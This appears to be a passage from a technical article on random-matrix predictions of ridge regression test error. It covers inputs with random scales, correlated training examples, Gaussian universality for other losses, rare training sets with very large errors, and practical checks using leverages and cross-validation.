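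If γ = 0.5 and ξ² is 1 − c or 1 + c with equal probability, the equation gives t = 1/√(1 − c²). For c = 0.8, t is 1.67, compared with 1 for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The short examples (ξ² = 0.2) have leverage 0.25 and the long ones (ξ² = 1.8) have leverage 0.75, so the fit absorbs most of the label noise in the long examples. For c = 0.1, t is only 0.5% higher than for Gaussian data.

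A local law is more sensitive than the test error to departures from the standard assumptions. In the two-valued model, Fan and colleagues find that the local law holds at its optimal precision only if c ≺ n^(−1/2). If c shrinks more slowly, the Marchenko–Pastur law still gives the overall histogram of the eigenvalues, but if c is fixed, it does not.

When p > n, the scales do not change the span of the training inputs, so for isotropic z the ridgeless bias keeps its usual value of r²(1 − 1/γ). The variance does change. The distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs is proportional to ξᵢ, and the variance sums the reciprocals of the squared distances, so it becomes

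σ²·E[ξ⁻²]/(γ − 1).

For c = 0.8 the extra factor is 2.78. A few very short inputs can therefore greatly increase the test error when p > n, whereas long inputs dominate the fit when p < n.

With a penalty and a general Σ, the same repair gives two equations for κ and q:

E[ξ²q/(1 + ξ²q)] = df₁(κ)/n and λ/κ = E[ξ²/(1 + ξ²q)].

The deterministic equivalent of R keeps its form, (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹, with this κ in place of the old one.

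The spectral part of this has been proved. El Karoui showed that the eigenvalue histogram of Σ̂ has a non-random limit for elliptical data and some generalisations, derived the equations for that limit, and concluded that the Marchenko–Pastur equation is not robust to such data. In the two-valued example, the step to λ = 0 is also justified, because every eigenvalue of XᵀX is at least 0.2 times the smallest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, where Z has the rows zᵢ.

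For other losses, *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) leaves the random-scale case as an extension and gives no written proof. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) shows that scales between two positive constants do not change the shape of the estimator's limiting distribution.

### Why Gaussian inputs are nearly the easiest

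For p < n and no penalty, the standard formula can hardly be too pessimistic about the average error. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that the average excess error of least squares is at least

σ²p/(n − p + 1)

for every distribution of the inputs, if the target is linear and the noise has variance σ². The exact Gaussian average is σ²p/(n − p − 1). At n = 200 and p = 100 the two are 0.990σ² and 1.010σ².

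The bound follows from treating the test input as example n + 1 and considering its leverage h among all n + 1 inputs. The n + 1 leverages sum to p and are interchangeable, so h averages p/(n + 1). The variance of the prediction at the test input is σ²·h/(1 − h). This is convex in h, so its average is at least its value at the average leverage, which is σ²p/(n − p + 1). The bound is nearly tight when all the leverages are nearly equal, as they are for Gaussian inputs, and uneven leverages increase the error. In the example with c = 0.8, averaging h/(1 − h) over leverages of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 1.67 again.

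On average, GCV gives the same wrong value as the standard formula here. Least squares has an average training error of σ²(1 − p/n) for any inputs of full rank, so GCV averages σ²/(1 − γ), which is 2σ² at γ = 0.5. The actual test error in the example is 2.67σ². Both estimates are wrong because they treat all the leverages as equal.

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation gives the correct test error. It divides each training residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, before squaring and averaging. The result is σ²·E[1/(1 − h)], or 2.67σ² here.

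One might also divide each input and its label by the input's length. The inputs then all have the same length, so the ordinary calculation applies. But the division amplifies the label noise of the short examples, and the excess error rises to 2.78σ².

### Correlated training examples

Time series, repeated measurements and near-duplicate documents all give training examples that depend on one another. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2025), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, work out this case for Gaussian data in which

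E[xₛⱼxₜₖ] = Cₛₜ·Σⱼₖ.

Here s and t index examples, j and k index features, and C is an n × n matrix of correlations between examples, whose diagonal entries average 1. The label noise may have its own correlations, with covariance σ²C′.

The leave-one-out step fails when the data contain examples closely related to xᵢ, because R₋ᵢ then still depends on xᵢ. In the extreme case, every example appears twice. With 400 rows, 200 of them distinct, p = 100 and no penalty, the fit is the same as on 200 independent examples, so the test error is 2σ² and the training error is 0.5σ². GCV, computed with n = 400, multiplies the training error by 1/(1 − 0.25)² and gives 0.89σ². This is below the noise variance σ², which is the lowest test error any predictor can achieve.

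The corrected theory needs a second effective ridge, κ̃, which does for C what κ does for Σ. The two numbers solve

(1/n)·tr C(C + κ̃I)⁻¹ = df₁(κ)/n and κκ̃ = λn/df₁(κ).

Write a₁ = (1/n)·tr C(C + κ̃I)⁻¹ and a₂ = (1/n)·tr C²(C + κ̃I)⁻². If the noise has the same correlations as the inputs (C′ = C), the test error on a fresh, independent example is

[κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β + σ²]/(1 − g), with g = (df₂/df₁)·(a₂/a₁).

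This is the usual formula with g in place of df₂/n, and for C = I the two coincide. The training error is proportional to the test error here too, which yields a corrected estimator that Atanasov and colleagues call CorrGCV:

test error ≈ training error × (κ/λ) × a₁/(a₁ − a₂).

For the duplicated examples, κ/λ = 2 and a₁/(a₁ − a₂) = 2. The training error of 0.5σ² becomes 2σ², as it should.

A more realistic example is a long series in which examples k steps apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ. For this C, a₁ = 1/√(1 + 2bκ̃ + κ̃²), with b = 1.81/0.19 ≈ 9.5. At γ = 0.5, with isotropic features and no penalty, κ̃ is 0.156 and κ/λ is 12.8. The training error is only 0.078σ², because the inputs and the noise both drift slowly and the model can fit most of the noise. The table compares this case with the others, in units of σ², with the actual errors computed from the corrected equations.

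| Training data (n = 2p, no penalty) | Standard formula | Actual test error | GCV | Exact leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Random scale, ξ² = 0.2 or 1.8 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Correlated inputs, noise correlated alike | 2.00 | 2.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlated inputs, independent noise | 2.00 | 7.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Exact leave-one-out fails in the last two rows because it predicts each example with a model trained on that example's neighbours. An older correction by Altman, designed for correlated noise, multiplies the training error by (κ/λ)², which gives 12.8σ² in the third row. In simulations with correlations that decay over about 100 steps, Atanasov and colleagues likewise found that one older estimator was too low and another too high, while CorrGCV followed the measured error and identified the best λ.

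The last row has no GCV-like correction. If C′ differs from C, the signal and the noise have different weights in the training error than in the test error, so no single multiplier works for every σ². The test error can still be predicted. For p < n and no penalty, it is σ²(1 + t), where t solves the random-scale equation with the eigenvalues of C in place of ξ². A scale mixture is the special case of a diagonal C with independent noise.

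Correlations also lower the double-descent peak when the noise is matched and raise it when the noise is independent. Near the peak, a small penalty λ acts like a penalty of λ times the average of 1/c over the eigenvalues c of C. In the example, that average is 9.5. The larger effective penalty lowers the peak for matched noise, though the ridgeless error still diverges at γ = 1. For independent noise and p > n, the ridgeless variance is 9.5 times as large as it would be without correlations.

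The exponents of power-law learning curves do not change, at least for the stationary series that Atanasov and colleagues consider. In those simulations, ordinary GCV estimates the rate of decay correctly but not the level of the error.

If C is known and the noise has the same C, multiplying X and y by C^(−1/2) before fitting makes the rows independent, so the standard formula and GCV apply again. In the example, this also lowers the error from 2.65σ² to 2σ². In practice, C must be estimated from the data, usually by assuming that the series is stationary. CorrGCV also requires an estimate of C.

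The derivation assumes Gaussian data whose features all share one pattern of correlation over time. Atanasov and colleagues expect the results to hold for other data, but know of no proof for dependent examples.

### Losses other than the squared one

Ridge regression is one case of empirical risk minimisation, which chooses weights b to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(xᵢᵀb, yᵢ) plus a penalty. For a general convex loss, most predictions are made by replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance, as in the replica calculation. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* gives a condition for this replacement to be valid.

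The condition concerns the score xᵀβ̂ of a test input x that is independent of the training data. In distribution,

xᵀβ̂ ≈ xᵀμ + αz,

where μ is the average of β̂ over training sets, α² = tr(Σ·Cov(β̂)), and z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x. The second term is Gaussian because the fluctuations of β̂ add up many small contributions from the training examples. The first term need not be. The score is Gaussian in the limit if and only if xᵀμ is.

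If x has independent entries and μ is spread over many of them, xᵀμ is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. It is not Gaussian if μ is concentrated on a few bimodal features, or if the inputs form clusters and μ points from one cluster to another. In a two-class task on MNIST digits, the Gaussian approximation did not match the histogram of the scores or the measured error, but the corrected density matched the histogram.

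The replacement for the Gaussian prediction is a set of fixed-point equations for μ, α and two further numbers, in which the averages run over the actual distribution of xᵀμ + αz. The loss enters through

e(u) = min over v of [(u − v)²/(2s) + ℓ(v, y)],

where s is one of the two further numbers. For a general loss, the average of e(xᵀμ + αz) depends on the entire distribution of xᵀμ. For the squared loss ½(v − y)², e(u) is (u − y)²/(2(1 + s)), a quadratic, and its average needs only means and covariances.

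Squared loss is therefore unaffected. If y = xᵀβ + ε with ε independent of x, the test error of ridge regression depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance, even when the score is visibly non-Gaussian. The simulations in the same work use 50 examples with 30 independent bimodal features and a loss that mixes squared and absolute error. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error when the loss was squared error alone, but not when it included some absolute error.

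As with random features, a Gaussian prediction can still fail for a model trained with squared loss if the test loss is different. Suppose the prediction error is 1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. Its mean square is 1.25, and its absolute value exceeds 2 for 2.3% of test inputs. For a Gaussian error with the same mean square, the fraction would be 7.4%.

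These results are less firmly established than the ridge theorems. The fixed-point equations depend on a conjectured extension of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. That theorem replaces an optimisation problem involving a Gaussian matrix with a simpler one involving two random vectors. The formula for the score also assumes that β̂ is asymptotically Gaussian. The ridge formula for mean squared error has separate proofs, at least for the input distributions that the local laws cover.

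The exemption for squared loss does not extend to random scales either. The work assumes that every smooth function of an input has a variance of at most a constant times its mean squared gradient. The length ‖x‖ has a gradient of length one, so its variance must stay bounded. But for x = ξz, the variance of ‖x‖ is about p times the variance of ξ, so it grows with p and violates the assumption.

### Rare training sets with very large errors

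Heavy-tailed features harm ridgeless regression less than one might expect. Least squares does badly when the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is too small, and bounding that eigenvalue from below takes much weaker assumptions on the tails than bounding the largest from above. Mourtada cites earlier proofs that bounded fourth moments of the sums uᵀx are enough for a strong lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue.

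It is the distribution of the error over training sets that has a heavy tail, and light-tailed inputs do not prevent this. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study independent features with a bounded density that is positive near zero, such as Gaussian or uniform ones, and average the error over the noise and over random true weights. For fixed n and p, they prove that the part of the ridgeless error due to noise exceeds a large value x with probability of order

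x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2).

When p ≥ n, the exponent comes from the distance between one input and the span of the others. When p < n, it comes from the distance between one column of X and the span of the other columns. In both cases the span leaves |p − n| + 1 directions free, so the distance is below a with probability of order a^(|p − n| + 1). A distance D contributes σ²/D² to the variance, so its contribution exceeds x when D is below σ/√x.

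The average error is therefore infinite if |p − n| is below 2, as in the exact Gaussian calculation, and the standard deviation of the error over training sets is infinite if |p − n| is below 4. An error above 2x is about 45 times rarer than one above x when |p − n| is 10, but only about 3 times rarer when it is 2. Simulation averages near the peak are unreliable because a few runs with very large errors can dominate them.

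Zhu and Lu simulated 200,000 matrices with six columns and 6, 7, 9 or 11 rows. For Gaussian entries, the fitted tail exponents were −0.495, −1.014, −2.105 and −3.290, compared with predictions of −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. The last discrepancy probably arises because steep tails are hard to measure even with that many runs. In the most extreme cases, almost all of the error came from the smallest eigenvalue.

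In the proportional regime with γ ≠ 1, the gap between the sample size and the dimension grows with n, and large errors become very unlikely. The probability that the error exceeds its limit by any fixed amount is exp(−(|1 − γ|/2 + o(1))·n·log n). At n = 200 and γ = 2, the leading term of the exponent is about −530. The constant |1 − γ|/2 does not depend on the size of the excess, because a single eigenvalue of order 1/n can add any fixed amount to the variance.

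This probability is smaller than any power of 1/n, so for γ ≠ 1 large errors do not contradict a bound stated with ≺. The notation is too strong when |p − n| stays fixed at d while n grows. The noise part of the error is then typically of order n. For Gaussian inputs, the known law of the smallest eigenvalue implies that the noise part exceeds this typical size by a factor n^ε with probability of about n^(−ε(d + 1)/2). Stochastic domination would require this probability to be smaller than every power of 1/n, so one can only say that the error divided by n is bounded in probability.

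The worst-case average test error can be infinite even far from the peak. If the features are random signs, two given columns of X are identical with probability 2^(−n), and the data then cannot separate their weights. Mourtada shows that for such inputs no estimator has a bounded average error over all β, even though at n = 200 nobody will ever see identical columns in practice. The average is finite if the inputs satisfy both the fourth-moment condition and a "small-ball" condition, which limits how often an input falls close to any given hyperplane, and if there are enough examples per feature.

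The derivation fails here when it takes the limit λ → 0, and a fixed penalty avoids that step. Each eigenvalue then contributes at most σ²/(4λn) to the variance, which is 0.0125σ² at n = 200 and λ = 0.1. The same cap removes the double-descent peak. The error can therefore change by a fixed amount only if a sizeable fraction of the eigenvalues move together, and Zhu and Lu show that this has probability at most exp(−cn²) for some positive constant c. Their rate depends on averaging over random true weights. For a single fixed β, the bias can also fluctuate with the direction of β relative to the sample eigenvectors, and these fluctuations are rare but more likely than Zhu and Lu's rate implies.

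Choosing a different model that fits the labels exactly does not help. If Xβ̂ = y, then X(β̂ − β) = ε, which fixes the component of the error β̂ − β in the span of the training inputs. For isotropic inputs, this component alone adds σ²·tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] to the test error, averaged over the noise. No exact fit has less error from the noise than the minimum-norm solution, so only a penalty or a wider gap between n and p reduces the risk.

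### Checks before trusting a prediction

El Karoui recommends plotting two histograms before using random-matrix formulas, one of the lengths ‖xᵢ‖/√p and one of the angles between examples. Under the standard models, the lengths are nearly equal and the angles are close to 90 degrees. In the two-valued example at p = 100, the lengths would cluster around 0.45 and 1.34, while most Gaussian inputs would have lengths within about 0.07 of 1. Near-copies appear in the second histogram as small angles.

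However, the lengths can vary widely even when the ridge formula holds, as they do when Σ has one very strong direction. The leverages are a more direct test because the derivation assumes that they are nearly equal. For Gaussian inputs with n = 200, p = 100 and no penalty, they are 0.50, give or take 0.05, so two clusters at 0.25 and 0.75 would be obvious.

The leverages also give the exact leave-one-out error from a single fit. If it disagrees with GCV, the examples probably vary in scale, and leave-one-out is more reliable. If the two agree, both may still be wrong because the examples are correlated. For time-ordered data, the test is to hold out a block at some distance from the training period. Atanasov and colleagues find that the error on a correlated test example is about 1 − ρ times the long-run error, where ρ is the share of the test input's variance that the training inputs predict.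 With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, ρ is 0.81 one step after the training period, so the measured error would be about a fifth of the long-run error. Twenty steps away, ρ is 0.015 and the bias is negligible. For repeated measurements, the equivalent test is to hold out all records from the same source together.

New unlabeled inputs allow another test, which works for one particular training set. For independent noise, the variance part of the error is σ² times the average of x₀ᵀRΣ̂Rx₀/n over new inputs x₀. One can compare this average with its predicted value, (df₂/n)/(1 − df₂/n), or γ/(1 − γ) without a penalty when p < n. A random scale, correlated inputs or an unlucky, nearly dependent training set all push the average up. The unlucky set cannot be detected from the leverages, because its inputs all have small components along some direction, and only new inputs show how large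 a typical component is.

A histogram of the scores xᵀβ̂ on held-out inputs is useful when the quantity of interest is not squared error. If it has two humps or a long tail, a Gaussian formula for misclassification, absolute error or the frequency of large errors may be wrong, even if the predicted mean squared error is right.

Gaussian data simulated with the estimated covariance satisfy the formula's assumptions by construction, so they cannot show whether it fails on the real data. Training on random subsets of the real examples and testing on the rest is a better check, provided the examples are independent. If p is within a few dozen of n, refitting with a modest ridge penalty also helps. A large drop in held-out error then suggests a few very small eigenvalues, in which case the ridge prediction at that penalty is safer.
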